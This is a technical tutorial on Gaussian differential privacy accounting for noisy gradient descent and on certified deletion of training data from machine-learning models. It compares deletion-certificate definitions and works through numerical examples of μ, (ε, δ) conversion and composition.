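# Gaussian Differential Privacy Accounting for Noisy Gradient Descent and Certified Deletion of Training Data

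## What a deletion certificate promises and how Gaussian differential privacy measures it

Certified deletion removes a record's influence from a trained machine-learning model and proves a limit on how much of that influence could remain. Most researchers call this certified unlearning. When someone asks for a record to be erased, the model's operator alters the model, and the certificate bounds how well anyone could tell the altered model from one that never used the record. Gaussian differential privacy measures how hard it is to tell the two models apart with a single number, μ. At μ = 0 no test does better than random guessing, and the protection weakens as μ grows.

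Deleting a stored training record does not change a model already trained on it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps, and the record affects the adjustment at each step. Every later step starts from the changed parameters, so the record's influence spreads, and no one can identify the part of the model that holds it. A request to remove this influence may rest on a legal duty or a contract. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) adds another reason for removal, data poisoning, in which an attacker has planted harmful training records.

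The obvious way to delete records from a model is to train a new one on the retained set, the data left after those records are removed. This removes their influence completely, but it requires a full training run for every request, which Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026) describe in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* as often computationally prohibitive.

### Exact and approximate deletion

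Exact deletion gives the same result as retraining without the record, but faster. For some models it is easy. A nearest-neighbour classifier keeps its training examples and labels a new case by looking up the closest ones, so the operator only has to delete the example. Another method splits the training data into shards and trains on each separately, so the operator retrains only the shard that held the record. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, has a closed formula for the solution without a given record, but the formula holds only at the exact minimum of the training error. Benarroch and colleagues point out that a model trained by gradient steps usually stops short of that minimum, which makes a certificate computed from the formula invalid.

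In approximate deletion, the operator starts from the trained model and runs further computation on the retained set. The result may differ from a retrained model, as long as the two are provably hard to tell apart. This can save a lot of computation. In their main experiments, Benarroch and colleagues train for T = 800 steps and delete with K = 80 steps.

The definition of "hard to tell apart" must require more than parameters close to those of the retrained model, because even a tiny difference can reveal that a deleted record was once in the data. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear regression with d inputs and d training records, where record i has a 1 in input i, zeros elsewhere, and the target value i. If training starts from zero, or penalises large coefficients, coefficient 7 is nonzero when record 7 is in the data and exactly zero when it is not. If a deletion procedure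 then shrinks that coefficient from about 7 to 0.0001, the parameters are almost identical to those of the retrained model, but anyone who sees that coefficient 7 is not exactly zero knows that record 7 was there.

Random noise can hide the remnant. If both procedures add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the coefficient, a remnant of 0.0001 is lost in it. If the standard deviation were 0.00001, the remnant would still stand out. How well the noise hides the remnant depends on the remnant's size divided by the noise's standard deviation, which in the simplest case is exactly μ.

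### Noisy gradient descent and sensitivity

The usual way to put noise into both training and deletion is noisy gradient descent. Each step has the form

θ(k+1) = φ_k(θ(k)) + ν_k ξ_k

where θ(k) is the list of all parameters after k steps. The map φ_k is an ordinary gradient step: it finds the direction in which the training error falls fastest and moves the parameters that way, by an amount that the step size η controls. If f is the total training error, φ(θ) = θ − η∇f(θ). The term ξ_k is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise, one independent number per parameter, and the step noise ν_k is its standard deviation after scaling.

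Papers define the noise parameter σ differently, and confusing the definitions makes a certificate wrong. Bok, Su and Altschuler (2024), in *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy*, add noise of standard deviation σ to the gradient before multiplying by the step size η, so their ν is ησ. Benarroch and colleagues use ν = √(2η)·σ. With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, ν is 0.01 under the first definition and about 0.14 under the second, roughly fourteen times as large.

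The other ingredient is the step sensitivity s_k, an upper bound on how far the deleted example can move the parameters in step k alone, starting from the same point. When the training error is a sum over examples, leaving one out removes its gradient from the step, which shifts the resulting parameters by η times that gradient's length. Some losses have gradients of bounded length by construction. Otherwise, the operator can enforce a bound by clipping, shortening any single example's gradient that exceeds a chosen length. With a maximum gradient length of 1 and η = 0.001, the step sensitivity is 0.001.

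Privacy researchers call two datasets neighbours if they differ in one record. For deletion, the natural version of this definition is that one dataset contains a record the other lacks. Bok and colleagues use another version, which compares datasets of equal size in which one record has different contents. Two gradients of length 1 can point in opposite directions, so this version doubles the sensitivity in the example to 0.002 and also doubles μ. A certificate should state which version it uses.

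### Differential privacy as a test that an attacker must fail

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, turns "hard to tell apart" into an inequality. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every set E of possible outputs,

P[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

The datasets are fixed, so the probabilities come only from the noise. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the probability of any outcome with the record is at most 2.72 times its probability without the record, plus 0.00001. One definition of certified deletion requires the same inequality to hold in both directions between the model after deletion and a reference model, though researchers disagree about which reference model to use. Guo and colleagues note that a model trained with differential privacy satisfies such a guarantee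 before anyone requests a deletion, because it barely depends on any one record. They also note that most such models lose significant accuracy, which is why a separate deletion procedure is worth having.

The numbers ε and δ are hard to picture. Wasserman and Zhou (2008), in *A Statistical Framework for Differential Privacy*, explained them in terms statisticians already understood. An attacker sees the released model and must decide whether a given record was used to produce it. The attacker may know everything except the noise draws, including both candidate datasets and the whole procedure. A false alarm is a claim that the record was used when it was not, and a missed detection is a claim that it was not used when it was. Wasserman and Zhou proved that when δ = 0, an attacker with a false alarm rate of γ detects the record with probability at most γe^ε. For ε = 1 and a 1% false alarm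 rate, this bound is 2.7%.

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, extended this to any δ and showed that it works in both directions. A procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if every test satisfies

false alarm rate + e^ε · missed detection rate ≥ 1 − δ,

together with the same inequality with the two rates swapped. So the definition of privacy simply is a limit on what tests can achieve.

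*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) uses a trade-off function to describe the full limit on how well an attacker can tell two distributions P and Q apart. For each α, the function T(P, Q) gives the smallest missed detection rate that any test can reach with a false alarm rate of at most α. If P and Q are identical, an attacker can do no better than flag at random, and the function is 1 − α. If they never overlap, the function is zero, so a higher curve means more privacy.

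The test is a thought experiment that nobody has to run, as Dong, Roth and Su (2021) explained in *Rejoinder*, and one can reason about it by proof even when the algorithm is complicated. A proved bound therefore covers attacks that no one has invented yet, unlike a record of failed attacks.

### The definition of μ

A whole curve is awkward to print on a certificate. Dong and colleagues therefore singled out one family of curves. Suppose the attacker gets a single number and must say whether it came from N(0,1), the standard bell curve, or from N(μ,1), the same curve shifted by μ. The best test is a threshold: declare "shifted" if the number exceeds t. The false alarm rate is then 1 − Φ(t), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, so a false alarm rate of α requires t = Φ⁻¹(1−α). The attacker misses when a draw from the shifted curve falls below t, which has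 probability Φ(t − μ). Put together, this gives

G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1−α) − μ).

A procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy, or μ-GDP, if for every pair of neighbouring datasets the trade-off function of its two outputs is at least G_μ everywhere. Telling which dataset produced an output is then at least as hard as telling which of the two bell curves produced a single draw. The outputs need not be Gaussian.

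For a single release with Gaussian noise, the GDP parameter can be computed exactly. Suppose a procedure computes a vector with sensitivity s from the data and adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation ν to each coordinate. For two neighbouring datasets, the outputs have Gaussian distributions with the same spread in every direction and means at most s apart. If we rotate the axes so that the first one runs along the line between the means, all other coordinates have the same distribution for both datasets and don't help an attacker tell them apart. Along the first axis, after we subtract one mean and divide by ν, the attacker must distinguish N(0,1) from N(D/ν, 1), where D is the distance between the means. Since D is at most s, the release is (s/ν)-GDP. If D equals s for some pair of neighbouring datasets, s/ν is the smallest μ for which the release is μ-GDP.

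In the running example, s = 0.001 and ν = 0.00373 give μ = 0.268. The number of parameters, d, does not appear in the formula, but it affects accuracy because noise of size ν in each coordinate moves the model by about ν√d in total.

This covers one step, but a training run has many. The gradient steps between noise additions are usually nonlinear, so the final parameters no longer follow a Gaussian distribution we can write down. Bounding μ for a whole run therefore takes further rules. The best known is composition, which gives the total μ when every intermediate result is treated as released.

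### Converting μ to ε and δ

Much of the literature, and probably most people who will ask for a certificate, still use ε and δ. The conversion from μ is exact. For a given ε, the smallest valid δ is the largest value that P[M(S) ∈ E] − e^ε · P[M(S′) ∈ E] can take over all sets E. For the two bell curves, the worst E contains the points where the shifted curve is more than e^ε times as high as the other. The ratio of their heights at x is exp(μx − μ²/2), which exceeds e^ε when x > ε/μ + μ/2. The probability of landing there is Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) under the shifted curve and Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2) under the standard one. Hence

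δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

*Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (Balle and Wang, 2018) proved this for a single Gaussian release, with s/ν in place of μ, and showed that the condition is both necessary and sufficient. Dong and colleagues stated the general result that a procedure is μ-GDP if and only if it satisfies the (ε, δ) guarantee for every ε ≥ 0, with δ from this formula.

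The older textbook rule sets the noise ν to s·√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε. It is valid only for ε below 1, and even there it adds more noise than necessary. Close to ε = 1, with δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives ν ≈ 4.85s, while the exact condition requires 3.73s. The rule fails for large ε because its noise shrinks like 1/ε, and Balle and Wang proved that the noise must shrink no faster than 1/√ε in that range.

No formula gives μ directly from ε and δ, but δ rises steadily with μ, so a program can find μ by bisection. The program needs accurate values for the tails of the normal distribution because the formula for δ subtracts two nearly equal numbers, as Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) warn in *Identification, Amplification and Measurement*. At μ = 0.268 and ε = 1, the two numbers are about 0.000161 and 0.000151, and a 1% error in the first would change δ by 16%.

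The table shows what four values of μ mean for an attacker. The detection rates for the round values come from *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025), and the row for 0.268 follows from G_μ.

| μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Highest detection rate at 1% false alarms | Highest detection rate at 10% false alarms | Largest gap between the two rates |
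|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.268 | 1.0 | 2.0% | 15.5% | 10.7 points |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.4% | 21.7% | 19.7 points |
| 1 | 4.4 | 9.2% | 38.9% | 38.3 points |
| 2 | 10.0 | 37.2% | 76.4% | 68.3 points |

In the first row, an attacker examines 1,000 models that never used the record and 1,000 from which an operator has deleted it, and sets the test to wrongly flag about 10 of the first group. The best possible test then flags about 20 of the second group and misses the other 980, and a third of its flags are wrong. The guarantee is strong but not perfect, because a flag still doubles the odds that the model once used the record.

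The acceptable size of μ is a matter of judgment. Dong and colleagues call μ = 0.5 reasonably private and μ = 1 borderline. At μ = 3, an attacker can hold both error rates to 7% at once, which they regard as basically no privacy.

### What a single pair or a Rényi bound leaves out

A certificate with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ is weaker than one with μ = 0.268. The μ-GDP guarantee implies that pair and infinitely many others, one for each ε, whereas the pair alone implies little beyond itself. Liu and colleagues worked out exactly which pairs imply which others. At ε = 0, δ is the largest gap between detection and false alarm rates, and the best bound that follows from (1, 10⁻⁵) is δ ≈ 0.46. The pair therefore allows a gap of 46 percentage points, compared with 10.7 in the table. A pair with δ = 10⁻⁵ also allows a procedure that publishes the record outright once in a hundred thousand runs. A 0.268-GDP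 guarantee rules this out, and its δ is already below one in a trillion at ε = 2.

The loss grows with ε. Gomez and colleagues examined the published settings of an image classifier trained for 2,000 steps with clipped, noisy gradients. The actual trade-off function limits an attacker to 61% detection at a 10% false alarm rate. Someone who knew only the (ε, δ) pair at δ = 10⁻⁵ would have to allow for 99.95% detection at the same false alarm rate, which is almost no protection.

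(ε, δ) pairs are also hard to compare, because a release with a larger ε can be more private. A Gaussian release with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ has μ = 1.26, and one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has μ = 1.31, so the first is more private at every false alarm rate. Such mismatches are likely in practice because researchers commonly choose δ according to the size of the dataset.

Rényi differential privacy, a popular alternative, bounds a kind of average of the likelihood ratio between the two outputs, at one or more settings called orders. These bounds are easy to add up over long computations. Bok and colleagues call the method "inherently lossy" because an average does not determine the error rates of the best test. In the running example, the most common conversion, applied at its best order to a release with μ = 0.268, gives ε ≈ 1.32 at δ = 10⁻⁵, while the true value is 1.0. Better conversions narrow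 the gap, but according to Gomez and colleagues some loss always remains. For the image classifier, they measured how far the true curve must shift, down and to the left, to lie under the curve implied by each kind of report. The shift was 0.1% for μ, 20.8% for the full set of Rényi bounds and 21.7% for a single (ε, δ) pair.

A deeper reason to prefer the trade-off function is how it treats post-processing, which is anything done to the released model afterwards, such as rounding its parameters or querying it a million times. Under any sensible measure of privacy, post-processing cannot make the record easier to detect. The μ-GDP guarantee has this property provided that the later work does not use the deleted record again, so it no longer holds if an operator fine-tunes the model on an old backup that includes the record. A theorem of the statistician David Blackwell supplies the converse.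 If one pair of distributions has a lower trade-off function than another, then some randomised procedure turns the first pair into the second. The trade-off function therefore ranks pairs by post-processing alone, and Dong and colleagues proved that neither (ε, δ) pairs nor Rényi bounds do so.

Anyone who knows μ can compute ε for whatever δ a regulator or customer prefers. But μ cannot be recovered from a single (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero. Gomez and colleagues show that for every such pair, some procedure satisfies it but has no finite μ. Even a pure guarantee of ε = 1 with δ = 0, which allows no chance of a privacy loss above ε, implies only μ ≈ 1.23 if nothing else is known about the procedure. A recipient who wants μ has to ask for it, or for the sensitivities and noise levels used to compute it.

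## Choosing which two models the certificate compares

Every deletion certificate compares the released model with a hypothetical one produced without the deleted records. Researchers have proposed several ways to produce this second model, and the choice affects whether training needs noise, how much noise deletion needs, and whether a useless model can be certified.

Let S be the full training set, F the records to delete, and S∖F the retained set. A training procedure A turns a dataset into a model. A deletion procedure U takes the trained model A(S), the retained set and F, and returns a new model. In their approximate form, the definitions below require, for every set E of possible models,

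P[U(A(S), S∖F, F) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[R(S∖F) ∈ E] + δ,

where R is a reference procedure that never sees F. They differ in the choice of R and in the datasets and requests for which the inequality must hold. Some also require it to hold with the two probabilities swapped.

### Comparing with a retrained model

The obvious reference is retraining, R(S∖F) = A(S∖F). *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) mainly uses an exact definition, which requires the output of U to have the same probability distribution as a retrained model for every dataset and every record. An appendix relaxes this to P[U(A(S), S∖F, F) ∈ E] ≤ (1/δ) · P[A(S∖F) ∈ E]. Here δ sets a multiplicative factor, whereas elsewhere in the literature it is an additive term, so δ ≈ 0.37 corresponds to ε = 1 with no additive term.

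The relaxed version bounds only one direction. Suppose retraining returns one of four models with equal probability, and deletion returns only the first two, each half the time. No model is more than twice as likely after deletion as after retraining, so the inequality holds with ε = 0.69. But an observer who sees the third model knows it came from retraining, a possibility that Ginart and colleagues acknowledge. Guo and colleagues require both directions, again for every dataset and every record. A certificate in μ covers both because the curve G_μ stays the same when the two error rates are swapped.

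Retraining is an awkward reference when training is deterministic, because A(S∖F) is then a single model θ′. The set E of all models except θ′ has probability zero under the reference, so the deletion output may fall in E with probability at most δ. Deletion must therefore output exactly θ′ with probability at least 1 − δ, but an output with Gaussian noise equals θ′ with probability zero. The operator must instead add noise during training, which lowers accuracy even if nobody ever requests a deletion.

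### Running the same pipeline without the record

In 2021 Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, avoided this problem by running the deletion procedure on both sides. Their reference is

R(S∖F) = U(A(S∖F), S∖F, ∅),

which means training without the records and then processing an empty deletion request. In their own version, U sees a few stored statistics in place of the retained set, so the operator need not keep the training data. The inequality must hold in both directions, for every dataset and every request of up to m records.

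Training can now be deterministic, because the deletion noise is added to both models. In the earlier regression example, where deletion leaves a remnant of 0.0001, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to both models gives μ = 0.01. If the retrained model has no noise, the same output fails certification for every ε and every δ below 1.

For noisy gradient descent, the operator takes T steps on S and then K steps on S∖F. The reference run takes all T + K steps on S∖F, with the same noise at each step. With T = 800 and K = 80, the reference run has 880 steps, but nobody has to carry it out.

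This reference is a retrained model plus deletion noise, so it is further from what most people imagine. An operator who adds noise only after a request also reveals that some deletion took place. The comparison also leaves out the original model A(S), which an observer may have copied before the request.

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) requires only that some reference procedure R without access to F exists, and that the same R works for all datasets and requests. Choosing R = A gives the retraining comparison, and choosing the pipeline as R gives the definition of Sekhari and colleagues, which the paper mostly uses. The paper bounds both directions and places no conditions on training. Its definition extends to a series of requests, but only if later requests are not chosen in response to earlier models. The printed inequality uses the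 probability of a single output, which is zero for any model with Gaussian noise. A certificate should state the inequality for sets of outputs, as above.

### Certifying one request

A guarantee for all datasets and requests must cover the most influential record anyone could delete. Benarroch and colleagues instead fix one dataset S and one request F. Their reference is U_F(A(S∖F), S∖F, ∅). The subscript F means that the operator has tuned the deletion procedure to this request, for instance by computing the noise it needs. They state the inequality in only one direction, but their bounds for deterministic training are derived from μ, so the other direction also holds in that case.

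The narrower promise does not cover other records, a series of requests, or an observer who knows that one of two people has left and wants to find out which. The noise level also depends on the deleted record, so printing it on the certificate reveals something about that record. Benarroch and colleagues leave this leak out of their main analysis and calculate the resulting privacy loss in an appendix.

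| Definition | Reference | Must hold for | Directions | Deterministic training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ginart and colleagues | A(S∖F) | every dataset and record | exact equality, or one in the relaxed version | only if deletion reproduces the retrained model |
| Guo and colleagues | A(S∖F) | every dataset and record | both | only if deletion reproduces the retrained model |
| Sekhari and colleagues | U(A(S∖F), S∖F, ∅) | every dataset, up to m records | both | yes |
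| Koloskova and colleagues | any procedure without access to F | every dataset and request | both | yes, with a suitable reference |
| Benarroch and colleagues | U_F(A(S∖F), S∖F, ∅) | one dataset and one request | one | yes |

None of these definitions protects the people whose records stay. Ginart and colleagues point out that a procedure that publishes its entire dataset can support perfect deletion by publishing the dataset again without the deleted record. A duplicate of the deleted record in the retained set is unprotected too, because the reference model also learns from it.

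### Why the certificate needs an accuracy requirement

Suppose U ignores its inputs and sets every parameter to zero. Under the pipeline comparison, both sides return zeros, so the procedure passes with ε = δ = 0. It also passes the definitions of Koloskova and colleagues and Benarroch and colleagues. It fails the retraining comparison unless training also returns zeros. The retraining comparison compares the output with a model the operator wanted, while the other definitions need a separate accuracy requirement.

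Too much noise has nearly the same effect. Koloskova and colleagues describe a simple baseline that shrinks the parameter vector to length at most C and adds Gaussian noise. Two such vectors are at most 2C apart, so μ = 0.268 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 7.5C per parameter. With a million parameters, the noise is about 7,500 times as long as the longest vector allowed, so the model is useless even though the certificate is valid.

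Sekhari and colleagues therefore define deletion capacity as the largest number of records a procedure can delete while keeping its expected error on new data within 0.01 of the best achievable, even if an adversary picks the records. For convex losses and a model with d parameters trained on n records, their method can delete on the order of n/d^(1/4) records. Differentially private training that ignores deletion requests has a capacity of about n/√d. With a million records and 10,000 parameters, the capacities are 100,000 and 10,000 deletions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

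This measure can penalise a perfect deletion. Suppose a model estimates the average of 1,000 coin flips, 500 of them heads, and 200 people whose flips were heads withdraw. Exact deletion gives 300/800 = 0.375, although the true average is 0.5. The squared error is 0.0156 above the best achievable, which exceeds the limit. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the difference between the model's error on new data and a retrained model's, which is zero here. This seems fairer to an operator who cannot control who withdraws, but users learn more from the original measure about whether the model still works.

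The certificate also needs a limit on computation. Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* that without one, retraining from scratch gives the highest deletion capacity. If computation were the only criterion, the best choice would be a model that ignores the data. They also show that the computation needed depends on how closely the deleted records resemble the rest. When they are similar, gradient descent followed by noise can delete a constant fraction of the dataset at a fixed accuracy, regardless of the number of parameters, provided the loss is smooth and strongly convex. When they are very different, deleting a single record this way can take longer than retraining.

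### Removing a record with one Newton step

Guo and colleagues designed a deletion procedure for linear models such as logistic regression. The total training error, with a penalty on large parameters, is

L(θ; S) = Σ ℓ(θ·xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λn/2)‖θ‖²,

and training finds its exact minimum θ*. At θ* the gradients of all the terms cancel. When the last record leaves, its share, Δ = λθ* + ∇ℓ(θ*·xₙ, yₙ), leaves too, and the gradient of the remaining error is −Δ. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the remaining error, describes how this gradient changes as the parameters move. If H were the same everywhere, the new minimum would be exactly

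θ⁻ = θ* + H⁻¹Δ.

Moving to θ⁻ is one step of Newton's method. For least-squares regression, H is constant, so the deletion is exact and ε = 0. For logistic regression, a small gradient remains at θ⁻. If every input vector has length at most 1, the gradient's length is at most 1/(λ²(n−1)), which is 0.01 for λ = 0.01 and about a million records.

Even a small leftover gradient can reveal the deleted record through its direction. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues add a random term b·θ to the training error, where b is a vector of Gaussian noise. Retraining then finds the θ where b and the gradient on the remaining data sum to zero, while after deletion they sum to the small leftover gradient. Either procedure could have produced any given θ, with slightly different values of b. If the standard deviation of b is much larger than the leftover gradient, the two values are almost equally likely.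 By Guo and colleagues' formula, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ require a standard deviation of 4.9 times the bound on the leftover gradient, or 0.049 in this example.

Like the closed formula for ridge regression, the method needs training to reach the exact minimum or come very close. Benarroch and colleagues tested it on a ridge regression that estimates depth in photographs. After 1,000 training steps, the Newton certificate gave a meaningless ε of about 4,000, and it became competitive only after about 5,000 steps. Noisy gradient descent gave an ε between roughly 1 and 10 at every training length tested. Inverting H also takes roughly d³ operations, which is about a billion for 1,000 parameters and a billion billion for a million.

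### One noisy step or two

Sekhari and colleagues moved the noise from training to the end of the Newton step. Pandey and colleagues analyse this version when the number of parameters is comparable to the number of records. Their criterion, Gaussian certifiability, requires that with probability at least 1 − φ over the random draw of the dataset, the deletion output and the pipeline reference satisfy the μ-GDP bound in both directions for every request of up to m records. They write ε for μ, so their ε = 0.75 means μ = 0.75 here.

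If the Newton step ends within a distance r of the retrained minimum and U adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν to each parameter, then μ = r/ν, as for any single Gaussian release. Pandey and colleagues proved that one noisy step meets the criterion while the accuracy gap to the retrained model shrinks to zero as the problem grows. The earlier *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) used a stricter criterion, with δ = 0, that required at least two steps even to delete one record.

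The difference comes from the noise. Gaussian noise cannot satisfy δ = 0 at any ε, because its likelihood ratio has no upper limit. The earlier analysis uses a form of Laplace noise with density proportional to exp(−ε‖b‖/r). In d dimensions this noise has an average length of dr/ε, or about √d·r/ε per parameter, compared with r/μ per parameter for Gaussian noise. After one Newton step r is of order 1/√d, so the Laplace noise per parameter stays about the same as the problem grows, while the Gaussian noise shrinks. A second step reduces r to order d^(−3/2), which is small enough that the Laplace noise per parameter shrinks too.

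Most of that Laplace noise is wasted. The privacy loss reaches ε only when the noise points along the line between the two models. In a typical direction, the loss is about ε/√d for a model with d parameters, or a hundredth of ε when d is 10,000.

Simulations by Pandey and colleagues fit this account. They ran logistic regressions with equal numbers of records and parameters, from 500 to 5,000, and deleted 1, 5 or 10 records with a single step. The accuracy gap to the retrained model fell roughly as 1/√d with Gaussian noise but did not fall with Laplace noise. On film reviews, with 3,161 parameters and 1,579 records, Gaussian noise was clearly better. On handwritten digits, with more records than parameters, the methods were about equal.

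These simulations set μ and ε to the same number, but the guarantees are not equal. With δ = 0, the privacy loss never exceeds ε, whereas under μ-GDP it can exceed any limit with a small probability. Because μ converts to an (ε, δ) pair for any δ above zero, one step is also enough under an (ε, δ) criterion, and the second step is needed only when δ must be 0. Pandey and colleagues report worse accuracy for an (ε, δ) version, but exact conversion from μ would give both versions the same noise, so a looser noise formula must explain the gap.

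The result covers only generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, trained to the exact minimum. The loss must be convex and smooth, with a strongly convex penalty that treats each parameter separately. The inputs' tails must be no heavier than a Gaussian's, and extreme target values must be rare. The number of deleted records must grow more slowly than n^(1/4), which is about 32 for a million records. The theorem gives the noise only up to slowly growing factors, so an operator has to estimate these before issuing a certificate.

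### What to write down before computing the cost

The first entry describes the reference procedure in enough detail for someone else to run it: the training and deletion steps, the noise in each, and the accuracy standard. For noisy gradient descent, the pipeline comparison is usually the practical choice because it allows training without noise. The final parameters alone cannot prove that the operator followed the procedure, because different datasets can produce the same model (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*).

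The certificate should specify whether it covers one deletion request or all of them, and whether people may choose requests after seeing the model. Ginart and colleagues show why the timing of that choice matters, using one of their clustering methods, which splits the data into random groups. If someone who can see the groups always deletes from the first, that group ends up smaller than a random split would make it, and the result no longer matches what retraining would produce.

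The guarantee also depends on whether F is one record or everything a person contributed. In a single Gaussian release, five records can move the mean five times as far as one, which raises μ from 0.268 to 1.34. A certificate for one record therefore offers little assurance to a patient with five scans in the training set.

Finally, the operator must decide whether the guarantee covers only the final model or every model released. If training was deterministic and the original model is public, an observer who knows the candidate datasets can check whether that model equals A(S) or A(S∖F), and noise added later cannot hide which one it is. A guarantee that covers both the original and final models needs noise in both, and the privacy loss from the first counts towards the total.

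## Adding up the privacy cost of every step

A single noisy step with sensitivity s_k and noise ν_k is (s_k/ν_k)-GDP, but training takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and each of them can use the record again. For an attacker who sees the model after every step, the total is

μ = √( Σ (s_k/ν_k)² ),

where the sum runs over all steps. Dong and colleagues proved this composition rule, and also that no smaller total holds in general. Each step may start from the output of the previous one, as in gradient descent. The operator must, however, be able to bound each step's cost before training starts, and the bound must hold whatever the earlier steps produce. The rule also covers an operator who releases only the final model, but it then often overstates the cost, because later noise helps to hide what earlier steps revealed.

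### Why the squares add up

We can rescale the outputs of two steps so that the noise in each has a standard deviation of 1. The record then shifts the first output by up to μ₁ = s₁/ν₁ and the second by up to μ₂ = s₂/ν₂. The two outputs, plotted as one point in a plane, come from a round cloud centred at (0, 0) without the record and, at the largest shifts, at (μ₁, μ₂) with it. As with a single release, we can turn the axes until one passes through both centres, and only the position along that axis helps the attacker. The attacker must therefore distinguish N(0,1) from N(μ,1), where μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂²) is the distance between the centres by Pythagoras' theorem. Each further step adds another perpendicular direction.

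In gradient descent, the record's effect on one step also changes where the next step starts. But the attacker sees that starting point and knows both candidate datasets, so they can compute where the next step would land without the record, before noise is added, and subtract that point from the output. This leaves fresh noise plus a shift of length at most s_k. The shift's direction may depend on earlier outputs, but the noise is equally strong in all directions, so only the shift's length affects the privacy cost.

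If 100 steps each have μ = 0.05, the total is μ = √(100 × 0.0025) = 0.5, whereas simple addition would give 5. If the attacker adds up the 100 rescaled outputs, the record shifts the sum by as much as 5, but the summed noise has a standard deviation of 10, so the ratio is again 0.5.

Accounting in (ε, δ) pairs greatly overstates the privacy cost here. At δ = 10⁻⁷, each of the 100 steps has ε ≈ 0.215, and adding up the pairs gives ε ≈ 21.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Advanced composition, a tighter rule that Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021) review in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, lowers this to about 16.5. Converting from μ = 0.5 at the end gives the exact value, 2.0.

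Because the rule squares each step's μ, a few large values dominate the total. Suppose 90 steps have μ = 0.02 each and 10 have μ = 0.15 each. The average is 0.033, a third lower than before, but the total μ is slightly higher, at 0.51. The 10 large steps account for 86% of the sum of squares. Leaving out the other 90 would only reduce the total μ to 0.47, while doubling the noise in the 10 large steps would reduce it to 0.30.

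### Where the step sensitivity comes from

The quantity s_k is the step size η times a bound on the length of one example's gradient. A loss is L-Lipschitz if moving the parameters by a distance r changes it by at most L·r. Its gradient is then never longer than L, so s_k = ηL at every step. In logistic regression, an example's gradient is its input vector multiplied by the difference between the predicted probability and the label. That difference lies between −1 and 1, so L is the length of the longest input vector allowed. Squared error has no such bound because the prediction error, and therefore the gradient, can grow without limit as the parameters move.

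Neural networks rarely have a useful Lipschitz bound, so operators clip each example's gradient g, multiplying it by C/‖g‖ if its norm exceeds a ceiling C. This gives s_k = ηC. The code then usually adds noise with standard deviation σC to the sum of the clipped gradients, where σ is a pure number called the noise multiplier. Multiplying by the step size η gives ν_k = ησC, so each step has GDP parameter s_k/ν_k = 1/σ, whatever η and C are. With σ = 20, 100 steps on the full dataset give μ = 0.5.

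Lowering the clipping ceiling at a fixed σ reduces the noise but not μ, and it distorts what the model learns. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that clipping can make an estimate inconsistent, meaning it stays wrong however much data the operator collects. Suppose a model estimates an average by minimising half the squared error, and the data are 0, 0, 0 and 10. The average is 2.5. With a ceiling of 1, the gradient from the value 10 is clipped to size 1, and the estimate settles at 1/3, where the gradients from the three zeros cancel it. A million records in the same proportions would give the same estimate.

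Using the ceiling for every record also ignores differences between them. In the run with σ = 20, if C = 1, a record whose gradient reaches the ceiling at every step has μ = 0.05 per step and 0.5 in total. A record that the model fits easily, whose gradient always has length 0.1, has μ = 0.005 per step and 0.05 in total. The standard calculation gives μ = 0.5 for both. This matters for deletion because hiding the influence of a record that barely moved the model should take much less noise.

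### When the cost depends on earlier outputs

The composition rule does not give a valid μ when applied to the gradient lengths logged for a record at each step of a run. Each length depends on the current parameters, and therefore on the noise in earlier steps, so another run would have produced different lengths.

As an extreme example, suppose the first step of a procedure is 0.1-GDP. For certain first outputs, which occur in 1% of runs, the procedure then publishes the record almost without noise. In the other 99% of runs, it stops after the first step. Combining the μ values logged during a run will therefore give μ = 0.1 in 99% of runs. But μ describes the whole procedure, which is far from 0.1-GDP because it exposes the record in 1% of runs.

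In *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) defined two tools for this situation. A privacy filter has a fixed budget and stops the computation before the total privacy loss would exceed it. A privacy odometer has no budget and gives a valid running total at any moment. They proved that an odometer's bound must sometimes be looser than that of ordinary composition by a small factor, so an operator who can choose a budget beforehand should use a filter.

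For GDP, a filter can use the same bound that applies when every μ_k is fixed in advance. *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Smith and Thakurta, 2022) proves that if Σ μ_k² ≤ μ₀² in every possible run, the whole procedure is μ₀-GDP, even when each μ_k depends on all earlier outputs. In the extreme case above, a filter with a budget of 0.1 would block the second step.

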